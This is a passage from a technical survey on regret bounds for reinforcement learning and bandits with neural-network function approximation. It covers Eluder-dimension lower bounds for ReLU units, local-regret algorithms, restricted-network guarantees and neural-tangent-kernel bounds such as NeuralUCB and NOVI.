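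Unlike the Eluder dimension, coverability depends on the MDP and its policies, not on how functions generalize. With one state and A actions, C equals A even if the rewards are linear in a few features. In a deterministic game, every reachable pair contributes 1 to the sum, so C is the largest number of pairs that policies can reach at a single step. Coverability therefore does not explain learning in games with very many reachable positions.

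### Complex observations with few hidden states

The strongest positive results for neural networks concern problems in which the observations are complicated but the underlying dynamics are simple. In a block MDP, the agent sees an observation, such as an image, that only one of the S hidden states can produce. Rewards and transitions depend only on the hidden state and the action. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves around a small grid but sees raw pixels. The Bellman rank is at most S and the coverability coefficient is at most SA, whatever the images look like.

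Completeness can also hold here. Suppose the learner has a set of networks that each sort images into S groups, and one of them recovers the hidden states. Suppose also that the function class contains, for every network, all tables with one entry per group and action. Because rewards and transitions depend only on the hidden state, the Bellman update of any function is a table over the correct network's groups, so it is in the class. The networks can be as complicated as the images require, and they affect the bound only through log 𝒩.

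The log 𝒩 factor can still be large. With 100 hidden states, 4 actions, H = 20 and ε = 0.05, GOLF's coverability bound is H²SA log(𝒩)/ε², or 6.4 × 10⁷ × log 𝒩 episodes. If the network has a million weights stored as 32-bit numbers, counting the possible networks gives log 𝒩 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁷, and the bound is about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ episodes. An agent that could see the hidden states would need about 3.2 million episodes.

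Images often contain changing details that the agent cannot influence, such as a television in the background. With such details, the coverability coefficient is still at most SA, where S counts only the hidden states that the agent's actions affect, but the Bellman rank can be arbitrarily large. The construction of a complete class no longer works either. If a network sorts images by what is on the television, the Bellman updates of its tables depend on the current programme, but the correct network ignores the programme. Xie and colleagues call their result for this setting a "luckiness" guarantee because it applies only if the chosen class happens to be complete.

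The table compares the conditions.

| Condition | What it measures | Example that satisfies it | Known to hold for neural networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Bellman rank | Independent directions in the matrix of average Bellman errors | Transition matrix of low rank, with unknown features | Yes, for any network, if there are few hidden states and no background noise; not in general |
| Low Bellman–Eluder dimension | How often a new policy can reveal a large average Bellman error | Generalized linear functions with completeness | As for Bellman rank, in the version with random actions |
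| Bilinear class | Linear structure in a chosen loss | Linear Q⋆ and V⋆ | Not in general |
| Small decision-estimation coefficient | Regret that the learner must accept to gain information | Finite MDPs | Not in general; exponentially large for a single ReLU unit |
| Coverability | How well one distribution can cover all policies | Few hidden states, even with background noise | Does not depend on the network, but the regret bound also needs completeness |

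## Do neural networks have low Eluder dimension?

The Eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs at which a fitted function can still be wrong. Regret bounds based on it are useful only when it is much smaller than the number of episodes. Li and colleagues proved that the Eluder dimension can grow exponentially with the input dimension n, even for a network with a single unit, which rules out one way of proving that neural networks learn quickly. Whether learning itself is hard depends on the reward and on what the learner is trying to find.

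### Exponentially many caps on a sphere

The unit in question is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The class contains every function

f(x) = ReLU(⟨θ, x⟩ + b),

where x has n entries and length at most 1, and the weights θ and bias b satisfy ‖θ‖² + b² ≤ R². Without the ReLU, these functions would be linear in n + 1 features and the Eluder dimension would be of order n log(R/ε).

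With the ReLU, a negative bias can make the unit zero almost everywhere. For a vector u of length 1, let

f_u(x) = (R/2) × ReLU(⟨u, x⟩ − 1 + 2ε/R).

This function equals ε at u and is zero wherever ⟨u, x⟩ is at most 1 − 2ε/R, so on the unit sphere it is positive only on a small cap around u. We can choose many centres on the sphere, each at least 2√(ε/R) from all the others. The inner product of any two centres is then at most 1 − 2ε/R, so f_u is zero at every centre except u. It agrees with the zero function at all the other centres but differs from it by ε at u. Each centre is therefore independent of all the others at a scale just below ε.

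It remains to count the centres. Li and colleagues use the fact that about (1/δ)ⁿ points fit at distances of at least δ from each other. Setting δ = 2√(ε/R) gives

Eluder dimension ≥ (R/4ε)^(n/2).

For R = 1, ε = 0.01 and n = 20, the centres are 0.2 apart and the bound is 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, even though the class has only 21 parameters.

The star number is just as large as the Eluder dimension because the order of the centres does not matter, whereas for the threshold functions the dimension was large only because the inputs came in an unfavourable order. The regret bound for bandits uses the dimension at scale ε = 1/K², where (R/4ε)^(n/2) grows much faster than K. With n = 20, the bound is trivial for any number of rounds.

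### Why two papers give different exponents

Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved an exponential lower bound of order ε^(−(n−1)), roughly the square of Li and colleagues' bound. The bounds differ because Dong and colleagues place the centres only ε apart. The scale of the functions does not explain the gap, since both proofs reduce to a unit with weights of length 1 and a peak of height ε.

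Centres ε apart are too close together. With ε = 0.1, two centres 0.1 apart have an inner product of 0.995. A unit that becomes positive when the inner product exceeds 0.9 has the value 0.095 at the neighbouring centre, almost as high as its peak of 0.1, so the functions do not agree there. A cap of height ε has a radius of about √(2ε), and the centres must be at least that far apart. This halves the exponent to (n − 1)/2.

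The exponents (n − 1)/2 and n/2 still differ because the count (1/δ)ⁿ is for a solid ball, while the surface of a sphere has one dimension fewer. For a fixed n and very small ε, the caps therefore give only the exponent (n − 1)/2. The figure of 10¹⁴ still holds, since calculating the area of the caps directly gives at least 2 × 10¹⁴ centres. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) also supports an exponent near n/2. For ReLU functions, it proves an upper bound of (4/√ε)ⁿ on a related measure that never exceeds the Eluder dimension.

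### When a large dimension means a hard problem

Dong and colleagues prove separately that learning can be slow for every algorithm, which a large Eluder dimension does not show by itself. In their bandit, the learner picks an action x of length at most 1 and receives the noiseless reward ReLU(⟨θ, x⟩ − 1 + ε), where θ is a hidden unit vector. The best action is θ, with a reward of ε.

Suppose ε = 0.1, n = 20 and θ is equally likely to point in any direction. An action earns a reward only if it falls in the cap around θ, which covers less than one part in 70 million of the sphere. Otherwise the reward is zero, and the learner can rule out only the directions close to that action. It therefore needs at least 35 million actions for an even chance of finding any reward, however it chooses them and however much computing power it has. For n = 100, the cap covers less than one part in 10³⁷. Dong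 and colleagues state a bound of order ε^(−(n−2)) on the number of samples, but their proof uses the same spacing, and correcting it again roughly halves the exponent. A bandit is an MDP with one step, so the lower bound also applies to reinforcement learning with neural networks.

As with the indicator functions, predicting these rewards at random inputs is easy, and only finding the peak is hard.

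Changing the sign of the reward removes the difficulty. If the reward is −ReLU(⟨θ, x⟩ − 0.9), every action with ⟨θ, x⟩ ≤ 0.9 is optimal, and a random action is almost certain to be one of them. Foster and Rakhlin note that the Eluder dimension is exponential for either sign, and that a different algorithm can do better than this measure suggests.

Removing the bias has a similar effect, because the reward ReLU(⟨θ, x⟩) is then positive on half of the sphere, and each positive reward gives an exact linear equation for θ. With n = 20, about 40 random actions give the 20 equations needed to find θ. The Eluder dimension is still exponential, because we can hold one entry of x constant, which turns its weight into a bias, and build the caps from the other 19 entries.

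### Optimism with a linear reward

Dong and colleagues' third lower bound concerns optimistic algorithms in particular. It shows that a rich function class can make them explore for an exponentially long time even when the true reward is simple. The learner knows that the reward of a unit vector x has the form

⟨w, x⟩/64 + α × ReLU(⟨v, x⟩ − 31/32),

with unknown vectors w and v and an unknown α between 0 and 1. A two-layer network can represent this with three ReLU units, two for the linear part and one for the peak. In truth α is 0 and w has length 1, so the reward is linear and its maximum is 1/64.

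The learner cannot rule out a peak in any direction it has not tried. A peak with α = 1 would add 1/32, twice the best reward the linear part can provide. An optimistic learner therefore keeps trying new directions, at least throughout the half of the sphere where the linear part is positive. Each attempt rules out peaks only within a small cap. For n = 20 this cap covers about 3 × 10⁻¹³ of the sphere, so the learner tries more than a trillion actions before it can settle on the best one. A learner that assumed a linear reward could determine w from 20 actions.

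But no other algorithm could guarantee a nearly optimal action for every function in this class with many fewer attempts, because some of the functions have a hidden peak. An algorithm that stops early does well if the reward is linear but misses a hidden peak. An optimistic algorithm carries out the full search in both cases, which is a good reason to avoid it only if hidden peaks are unlikely or the learner can accept missing them.

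Dong and colleagues suggest that practical experience supports this conclusion. They report that researchers have not found optimism useful in deep model-based reinforcement learning, where a network learns to predict the environment. One reason they give is that an optimistic search over networks finds models that predict enormous rewards.

### Which networks escape the lower bound

The caps need an activation function with a flat part. If the slope of the activation always lies between μ and L, with μ above zero, Li and colleagues' version of an earlier result by Russo and Van Roy bounds the dimension of a single unit by order

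n × (L/μ)² × log(RL/ε).

A "leaky" ReLU, for example, multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. If that constant is 0.1, (L/μ)² is 100, and the dimension grows only in proportion to n, up to logarithmic factors. For an ordinary ReLU, μ is zero, so the bound is infinite.

This protection disappears with a second unit. If σ is the leaky ReLU with constant 0.1, then

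ReLU(z) = [σ(z) + 0.1 × σ(−z)] / 0.99,

so two leaky units can reproduce an ordinary one, and with it all the caps. Dong and colleagues conclude that the exponential lower bound on the dimension holds for two-layer leaky networks. They conjecture that deeper networks extend the impossibility result to a broader set of activations.

Even for a single unit, a strictly increasing activation may not help much if parts of it are nearly flat. Li and colleagues left open whether the factor (L/μ)² is necessary. Bakhtiari and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound for logistic units, so some dependence on the slope is unavoidable.

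Networks with polynomial activations are an exception. If every hidden unit squares its input, a two-layer network computes a polynomial of degree 2, however many units it has. With n = 20 inputs, this polynomial is linear in 231 known features, so the Eluder dimension is at most of order 231 log(1/ε) if the coefficients are bounded.

**Trained weights.** The lower bounds cover all weights up to a given length, but the hard cases use unusual ones. The bias has to cancel nearly all of the largest value that ⟨θ, x⟩ can take, so that the ReLU unit is zero on nearly all inputs. Gradient descent does not adjust the weights of a unit that is zero on every training input, so it has no direct way to move the region where the unit is nonzero between untested directions. The functions that training produces may form a much smaller class with a lower Eluder dimension. The lower bounds do not rule out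 a proof based on this, but it would have to describe that class and show that it still contains a good approximation to the true reward or Q-function.

### Low dimension without linearity

Li and colleagues used the class of parity functions to separate low Eluder dimension from linearity. Each input is a list of n signs, +1 or −1. Each function multiplies the signs in a fixed set of positions unknown to the learner.

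To bound the dimension, suppose the learner has seen the values of a parity function f at two inputs x and y. It then also knows f at their entrywise product, where the value is f(x) × f(y). At the start, it knows f only at the input of all +1s, where every parity function equals 1. Each time the learner observes f at an input whose value was still uncertain, the number of known values at least doubles. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so this can happen at most n times, and the Eluder dimension is at most n.

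Writing these functions as a generalized linear model takes at least 2^(n/2) − 1 features, although the class has Eluder dimension at most n. This lower bound is 1,023 features for n = 20 and about 10¹⁵ for n = 100.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) makes a similar comparison for classes of policies. Some have a small Eluder dimension even though representing them by linear decision rules takes very many features. Li concludes that guarantees based on the Eluder dimension reach far beyond linear and generalized linear models. The theory does apply that broadly, but parity functions have a small Eluder dimension because an exact algebraic rule determines their values at unseen inputs. ReLU networks with free biases have no such rule, and the caps show that their Eluder dimension can be large.

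### Settling for a local optimum

Because finding the best action can take exponentially many samples, Dong and colleagues propose the weaker goal of low local regret. Local regret compares the learner's reward in each round with that of the worst approximate local maximum. An action is an approximate local maximum if the reward's slope there is at most ε and its upward curvature in any direction is at most of order √ε.

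Their algorithm, ViOlin (Virtual Ascent with Online Model Learner), assumes that rewards have no noise and that the slope, the curvature and the rate at which the curvature changes are all bounded. It has no exploration bonus. In each round it does the following:

1. An online learner uses the past data to produce a probability distribution over reward models.
2. The algorithm plays the action with the highest predicted reward, averaged over this distribution.
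3. It measures the true reward at this action and the previous one. By playing actions very close to the previous one, it also measures the slope and curvature there in random directions.
4. It adds these measurements to the data, so that the learner has to predict slopes and curvatures as well as rewards.

Suppose the models correctly predict the slope at the previous action, and this slope is at least ε. If the curvature is at most c, the models predict that some nearby action has a reward at least ε²/(4c) higher. The algorithm plays the action with the highest predicted reward, so the true reward also rises by about that much if the prediction is accurate. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, with c = 1 and ε = 0.1 the algorithm can make at most 400 such improvements before reaching an approximate local maximum, unless prediction errors undo some of them.

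The total squared prediction error over K rounds depends on the sequential Rademacher complexity of the loss, which measures how well the class can fit random signs on inputs that arrive one after another. This complexity is typically of order √K. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the errors themselves then add up to at most order √(K × √K) = K^(3/4), and the local regret is of order K^(3/4)/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an average local regret of 0.1 with ε = 0.1 takes 10¹² rounds.

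Bounding this complexity measure is a much weaker requirement than bounding the Eluder dimension. An online learner only has to predict well at the actions the algorithm plays, so peaks in untried directions don't increase its error. For two-layer networks with smooth activations and bounded weights, the local regret depends on n only through logarithms, whereas a model-free method that estimates gradients needs a number of samples polynomial in n.

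The guarantee is of little use for rewards with large flat regions. In a smoothed version of the hidden-cap bandit, every action with zero reward is a local maximum, so ViOlin can receive zero reward forever without incurring any local regret.

If every local maximum is also global, the result does bound ordinary regret. This condition holds, for instance, when a two-layer network has only negative output weights and an increasing, convex activation, because the reward is then a concave function of the action. The regret bound in this case is of order K^(7/8). For a linear bandit with a finite set Θ of candidate weight vectors, it is of order K^(15/16) × (log|Θ|)^(1/16). This bound does not depend on n, but it guarantees an average loss of 0.1 only after at least 10¹⁶ rounds, ignoring constants.

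**Noise.** The algorithm estimates a slope by dividing the difference between two rewards by a tiny distance, which would magnify any noise. Better estimation cannot fully solve this problem, as Dong and colleagues show with a linear bandit whose weight vector has a single 1 in one of n positions and whose rewards include standard Gaussian noise. The class has only n members, so the logarithm of its size is small, but any algorithm needs on the order of n samples to find an approximate local maximum. An action has length 1, spread across n positions, so on average it reveals little about each. Noise therefore rules out bounds independent of n, although a bound polynomial in n would still be possible.

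**From actions to policies.** ViOlin extends to MDPs with deterministic transitions and rewards, with the policy's parameters in place of the action. The learner trains its model to predict the next state. The policy must be random, because the gradient of the total reward with respect to a deterministic policy's parameters can be exponential in H. Randomness also makes it possible in the proof to bound errors in this gradient by errors in the predicted states. The local regret is again of order K^(3/4)/ε², multiplied by the fourth root of log|Θ| and a polynomial in H and the smoothness constants.

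These results bound the number of samples but not the amount of computation. The proof uses an online learner that is known to exist but may be impractical for networks, and ViOlin has to find the action with the highest predicted reward, which can be a hard optimization problem.

### Global guarantees for restricted networks

Another response is to keep the global goal and restrict the network. Xu, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks*, study rewards of the form

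ReLU(⟨θ₁, x⟩) + … + ReLU(⟨θ_k, x⟩),

with noise, where x can be any unit vector. The k units have no biases, their weight vectors have length 1, and no two of these vectors may be nearly equal or nearly opposite. Every output weight is 1. These conditions exclude the small caps, because each unit is positive on half of the sphere.

The algorithm, OFU-ReLU, first plays random actions and fits a network to the rewards. Once it has estimated each θᵢ, it can determine which units are positive at a given action, except near the boundaries where a unit switches on. Away from those boundaries, the reward is linear in known features, which are a copy of x for each positive unit and zeros for the rest. The algorithm then switches to an optimistic method for linear bandits.

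The random phase may identify a unit's weight vector only up to its sign, and the wrong sign would reverse the prediction of when the unit is positive. A second set of features corrects for this, since ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) differ only by the linear term z. The linear bandit therefore has 2kn features.

This plan works only if the best action is not on a boundary. At a boundary the reward bends upwards, so moving in one direction or the other increases it, and the best action cannot be there. Its distance from the nearest boundary, ν, is therefore always positive, though it may be small. The regret is

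Õ(kn√K + k¹⁴n³ × max{1/ν⁸, n⁴}).

Xu and colleagues describe this as the first √K bound for bandits with ReLU networks that does not rely on a kernel approximation. A version that does not require knowledge of ν has the same leading term.

Neither term is exponential in n, but the second is very large. With two units, n = 20 and ν of at least 0.22, the random phase lasts about 10¹³ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Xu and colleagues simulated the algorithm with a random phase of only 20 rounds out of 1,000, and it still had lower regret than a linear bandit method and three versions of a neural one. The rewards came from networks of the assumed form, and the learner chose among 1,000 random actions in each round. The proof therefore seems to greatly overestimate how much exploration is needed for typical networks of this kind. Xu and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends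 to several layers or to activations that are not piecewise linear.

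## What do bounds for infinitely wide networks assume?

Many regret bounds for neural networks assume an extremely wide network instead of restricting the weights. In a very wide network, gradient training changes each weight so little that the output is almost a linear function of the changes. The methods for linear MDPs then apply, with the network's gradient as the feature vector. The resulting bounds depend on a new measure of complexity instead of the Eluder dimension, and this measure can be nearly as large as the number of episodes.

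### Why a very wide network barely moves

Consider a two-layer network with m hidden units,

f(z; W) = (1/√m) Σ bⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, z⟩),

where z is a unit vector with n entries that describes a state and action, σ is the activation function and W contains the hidden weight vectors wⱼ. At the start, each wⱼ is random with length about 1, and each output weight bⱼ is +1 or −1. The units come in pairs with equal wⱼ and opposite bⱼ, so the initial output is zero everywhere. Training changes only W.

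If training moves each wⱼ by δⱼ, Taylor's theorem gives

f(z; W) = (1/√m) Σ bⱼ σ′(⟨wⱼ, z⟩)⟨δⱼ, z⟩ + remainder,

where wⱼ now stands for the initial weights. The sum is linear in the changes δⱼ. Its coefficients form the gradient φ(z) of the network at its initial weights, a fixed vector of mn features. If the second derivative of σ is at most 1, the remainder is at most (1/(2√m)) Σ ‖δⱼ‖².

To raise the output by about 1, each unit's weight vector only has to move by about 1/√m in the right direction. Each unit then contributes about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m, and the m contributions add up to about 1. The squared movements also add up to about 1, so the remainder is at most about 1/(2√m). With a million units, each weight vector of length 1 moves by about 0.001, and the linear formula is accurate to within about 0.0005.

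Fitting many noisy observations requires the weights to move further. Suppose the training loss is the squared error plus a penalty of λ Σ ‖δⱼ‖². The initial network predicts zero, so with K targets between 0 and 1 its loss is at most K. If training does not increase the loss, Σ ‖δⱼ‖² is at most K/λ, and the remainder is at most K/(2λ√m). This argument guarantees a small error only if the width is much larger than K², which means more than 10¹² for a million observations. Zhou, Li and Gu prove a similar limit on movement for deeper networks in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2020).

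### From gradient features to a kernel

The linearised network has mn features, so bounds that grow with the number of features are useless. But the predictions of ridge regression depend on the features only through their inner products,

⟨φ(z), φ(z′)⟩ = ⟨z, z′⟩ × (average over units of σ′(⟨wⱼ, z⟩) σ′(⟨wⱼ, z′⟩)).

As the width grows, the average over random units approaches its expected value, and the inner product approaches a fixed function k(z, z′). This function is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. For a ReLU, σ′ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the expected value is the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs. If the angle between them is α, then

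k(z, z′) = cos α × (π − α)/(2π).

The kernel is ½ for identical inputs, 1/6 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. Training the output weights as well adds a second term to the kernel. The trained network's prediction at z is then approximately a weighted sum of k(z, zᵢ) over the past inputs zᵢ, with weights found by solving a single linear system. The kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is the set of functions that its features can represent with a weight vector of finite length. A function's norm in this space is the length of the shortest such vector.

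The regret proof for linear MDPs bounded the total uncertainty at each step by the logarithm of a determinant, which was at most d log(1 + K). For a kernel, the same logarithm equals log det(I + G/λ), where G is the K × K matrix of kernel values between the past inputs. The number of features no longer appears. The information gain is half the largest value of this logarithm over all sets of K inputs. The effective dimension is

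d_eff = Σ gᵢ/(gᵢ + λ),

where the gᵢ are the eigenvalues of G. A direction counts almost fully if its eigenvalue is much larger than λ, and hardly at all if it is much smaller. With λ = 1 and eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the effective dimension is 2.5. As *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) notes, the two measures agree up to logarithmic factors, so d_eff stands for either of them below.

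### NeuralUCB

NeuralUCB, an algorithm by Zhou and colleagues, is for contextual bandits. In each of K rounds, the learner sees A options, each described by a vector with n entries, picks one and receives a noisy reward. The algorithm predicts each option's reward with a neural network and adds the elliptical bonus from linear bandits, using the network's current gradient as the feature vector. It picks the option with the highest total, then retrains the network from its initial weights.

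The regret is of order

√(d_eff K) × (√d_eff + B),

up to logarithms. Here d_eff is for the kernel matrix of all AK options, and B is the smallest norm of any function in the RKHS that matches the true mean rewards at all those options. If B is at most of order √d_eff, the regret is of order d_eff√K.

Zhou and colleagues say they assume only that the reward function is bounded. They can do so because a wide enough network can fit any values at finitely many inputs, provided that the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the kernel matrix is positive. For ReLU networks, λ₀ is positive if no two options are parallel. But the bound grows with B, and for arbitrary rewards between 0 and 1, B² can be as large as AK/λ₀, which makes the bound at least of order K. A rate of √K therefore requires a further assumption that keeps B small, such as a bounded norm of the reward function in the RKHS. It also requires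 d_eff to stay small.

The proof also requires a width of at least order K⁷ and (AK)⁶, ignoring depth and logarithmic factors. In one set of experiments, with K = 10,000 rounds and A = 4 options, K⁷ is 10²⁸, but Zhou and colleagues used a width of 20. They note that the required width is probably not tight. NeuralUCB had lower regret than a variant that kept the gradient features fixed at their initial values, so the fixed-kernel approximation does not fully explain its performance.

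### Optimistic value iteration with wide networks

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to MDPs. Their algorithm, NOVI (neural optimistic least-squares value iteration), is LSVI-UCB with a network in place of the linear regression and the network's gradient as the feature vector in the bonus. For a network with 2m hidden units, the regret is of order

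H²√(d_eff(d_eff + log 𝒩)) × √K + poly(K, H) × m^(−1/12),

up to logarithms, where 𝒩 is the covering number of the value functions that the algorithm could produce.

The first term arises the same way as in LSVI-UCB. Adding up the bonuses contributes a factor of √d_eff, and the size of the confidence intervals contributes a factor of √(d_eff + log 𝒩). When H = 1, there is no next state to estimate, so the covering number disappears. For a kernel with d features, the first term is √(d³H⁴K), as in LSVI-UCB.

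**The required width.** The second term is the cost of treating the network as linear. If the polynomial were simply K, keeping this term below √K would require m^(1/12) to be at least √K, and so m to be at least K⁶. For a million episodes that is 10³⁶ units. The actual polynomial is larger. The theorem requires m to be at least of order

β¹² K¹³ H¹⁴ (log m)³,

where β is the multiplier of the bonus and is at least H. With a million episodes and H = 20, this exceeds 10¹¹¹ even without the logarithm. The running time is polynomial in m, K and H, but a polynomial in such a large number does not describe a practical computation. A narrower network may work just as well, but the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the ordinary ReLU.

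**The assumption on Bellman updates.** The abstract describes the results as holding "without additional assumptions on the data-generating model". But the theorem for networks assumes that for every step h and every function Q from states and actions to the interval from 0 to H, the Bellman update of Q has the form

∫ σ′(⟨w, z⟩) ⟨z, a(w)⟩ p₀(w) dw,  with ‖a(w)‖ ≤ RH/√n for all w.

Here p₀ is the density of the initial weights and R is a fixed constant. Such a function is an infinitely wide linearised network, in which a(w) describes how far each unit moves. Like the assumption behind F-LSVI, this assumption is much stronger than Bellman completeness. It is close to an infinite-dimensional version of the linear MDP assumption and restricts the transitions as well as the rewards. Yang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the kernel version of the algorithm: the rewards, and the probability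 of each next state as a function of the current state and action, both have norm at most 1 in the RKHS.

The assumption fails for a robot whose next position is a continuous, deterministic function of its current position and action. Let Q be H if the robot is to the right of some line and 0 otherwise. The Bellman update then jumps by H between state-action pairs that lead just to the left of the line and those that lead just to the right. Functions of the required form are all continuous, so none can jump like this. Random noise in the robot's movements would turn the jump into a slope, but with little noise the slope is steep and R may have to be very large. Long and Han (2023) similarly note in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that a condition requiring transitions to have a density excludes many interesting deterministic MDPs.

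### How large is the effective dimension?

Even when all these assumptions hold, the bound is useful only if d_eff is small. Suppose the j-th eigenvalue of the kernel, for inputs spread over the whole space, decays like j^(−γ). With K observations, the matching eigenvalue of G is about K × j^(−γ). This exceeds a constant λ only for roughly the first K^(1/γ) directions, so d_eff is about K^(1/γ). A smooth kernel has a large γ because its eigenvalues for rapidly varying functions are tiny.

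The ReLU kernel has a sharp bend where two inputs coincide, and its γ is only n/(n − 1). In *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022) report that the best known bound on its information gain is of order K^((n−1)/n). A regret bound of d_eff√K is then of order K^(3/2 − 1/n), which is at least K for every n ≥ 2, so the bound is vacuous.

Kassraie and Krause used a variant of NeuralUCB to improve the regret bound for ReLU networks to √(d_eff K). The earlier bound has an extra factor of √d_eff because the learner's choice of inputs depends on the noise in earlier rewards. The confidence intervals can be narrower by about this factor if the inputs are independent of the noise, and the variant arranges the data so that the narrower intervals apply. Salgia and colleagues report that such methods explore too much in experiments and propose one that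 also uses lower confidence bounds to limit exploration.

The improved bound is of order K^((2n−1)/(2n)), which is only slightly below K. With n = 10 it is K^0.95, so the average regret falls like K^(−0.05). Halving the average regret then takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much data. Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes 10²⁰ rounds.

Smoother activations give regret bounds that grow more slowly. Salgia and colleagues study the activation max(0, u)^s, which is the ordinary ReLU when s = 1 and gets smoother as s increases. They prove a regret bound of order K^((2n+2s−3)/(2n+4s−4)). The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the average regret under this bound.

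| Activation | Regret bound, n = 10 | Extra data, n = 10 | Extra data, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | K^0.95 | 1 million times | 2 × 10⁶⁰ times |
| ReLU squared | K^0.875 | 256 times | 3 × 10²⁰ times |
| ReLU cubed | K^0.82 | 49 times | 3 × 10¹² times |
| Limit of infinite smoothness | K^0.5 | 4 times | 4 times |

A smoother activation also means a stronger assumption, because the reward function must belong to a smaller RKHS.

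The requirements are stricter for MDPs because of the covering number. Long, Han and E (2021), in *An L^2 Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensions*, point out that Yang and colleagues' bound for polynomially falling eigenvalues is trivial unless γ exceeds n + 2. With n = 10, γ must exceed 12, but the ReLU kernel's γ is about 1.1. Salgia and colleagues' rates correspond to γ = (n + 2s − 2)/(n − 1), so s would have to exceed 50 for the same n.

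When the eigenvalues fall exponentially, the regret bound grows as √K times large logarithmic factors. For the squared exponential kernel, a standard smooth kernel, Yang and colleagues' bound is of order H²(log K)^(1+1.5n)√K. With n = 10, the logarithm is raised to the 16th power. Even if we ignore H and all constants, the bound stays above K until K reaches about 10⁷¹.

*Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) sharpens the information-gain bound for Matérn kernels, a widely used family with adjustable smoothness, and derives new bounds for several other kernels. For MDPs, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, determine the best possible dependence of regret on K when rewards and transition densities belong to the RKHS of a Sobolev kernel, a class that includes Matérn kernels. Their algorithm, SOVI, separates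 the choice of the first action from the estimation of later values, and its regret matches their lower bound in K. For fixed smoothness, the other factors in the bound are polynomial in the dimension of states and actions, the norms of the rewards and transitions, and H. This partly solves an open problem that Vakili posed in 2024, but it still requires smooth transitions.

A method that assumes much less structure can have nearly the same regret rate as the ReLU kernel. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes Kernel-UCBVI, which averages over nearby observations and uses a limit on how fast values can change with distance. Its regret is of order H³K^(2n/(2n+1)), where n is the covering dimension of the states and actions. For n = 10 this is K^0.952, compared with K^0.95 for the ReLU kernel in bandits.

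These rates hold even if the inputs fill an n-dimensional space, but the effective dimension of the actual data can be much smaller. If only 50 distinct inputs ever occur, the effective dimension is at most 50, whatever n and K are. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) relies on this possibility when it applies an NTK regret bound to training language models. Its theorem gives a √K rate if the effective dimension stays bounded, which the paper says can happen when the inputs have a low-dimensional structure. Its experiments use models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

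### Can a bound avoid the effective dimension?

*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) shows that the regret bound for NeuralUCB can grow at least in proportion to K. One simple case is when all the options are orthogonal to one another. The ReLU kernel above is then ½ for each option with itself and 0 for every other pair, so the kernel matrix G is half the identity. With λ = 1, log det(I + G/λ) is AK × log 1.5. The effective dimension therefore grows like AK, up to logarithms, so d_eff√K exceeds the trivial bound of K.

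This applies to the bound, and the algorithm's actual regret can be smaller. If every option had the same reward, for example, NeuralUCB would have no regret, however large the effective dimension. The problem with the bound remains, though. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) calls the growth of the effective dimension "a known issue", but its own bound for networks also depends on that dimension.

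Deb and colleagues propose NeuSquareCB, an alternative for a finite number of actions. It predicts each action's reward with a wide network and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. It picks each other action with a probability that shrinks the further its prediction is below the highest. This scheme, from earlier work by Foster and Rakhlin, has regret of order √(AKR), where R is the regret of the predictions, meaning the learner's total squared error minus that of the best network in hindsight.

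They state that R is of order log K, which would make the regret Õ(√(AK)), with no effective-dimension factor, even if an adversary chooses the options. They assume that mean rewards are a fixed function of the option, the kernel matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue, the activation is smooth and the network is very wide. The learner also adds small random perturbations to the network's output and keeps the weights within a distance of order √K/λ₀ of their initial values.

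This bound cannot hold in such generality. Suppose the learner sees two new options in each of K rounds, all of them orthogonal to one another, which takes 2K dimensions. Each option's reward is 0 or 1, fixed in advance by a separate fair coin flip. Past rewards carry no information about the new options, so any learner earns ½ per round on average, while the better of the two options earns ¾ on average. Every algorithm therefore has an expected regret of K/4, or 250,000 after a million rounds, while √(AK) is about 1,400. The example satisfies the assumptions, and the smallest eigenvalue does not shrink as K grows.

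The error appears to lie in how the proof uses the perturbations. The proof requires each round's loss to have a unique minimum and to rise quadratically from that minimum, at a rate that does not depend on the width m. But one observation constrains the weights in only one direction, and by Deb and colleagues' calculation, the perturbations guarantee a curvature of only about 1/√m in the other directions. The experiments do not test this step, because the algorithms ran without the perturbations. NeuFastCB, a related algorithm, had the lowest regret in those experiments, which used six classification datasets.

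A weaker bound still holds if some network within a fixed distance of the initial weights predicts the mean rewards well. Ordinary online gradient descent then has R of order √K, and the regret is of order √A × K^(3/4). Deb and colleagues note that this rate follows from earlier results. It contains neither n nor the effective dimension. Halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds, and with four actions, reaching an average of 0.1 takes about 160,000 rounds, ignoring constants. In the coin-flip example, a network that matches all the rewards is at a distance of order √K from the initial weights, so the bound rises to at least order K, which is consistent with the example.

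### Worst-case errors and average errors

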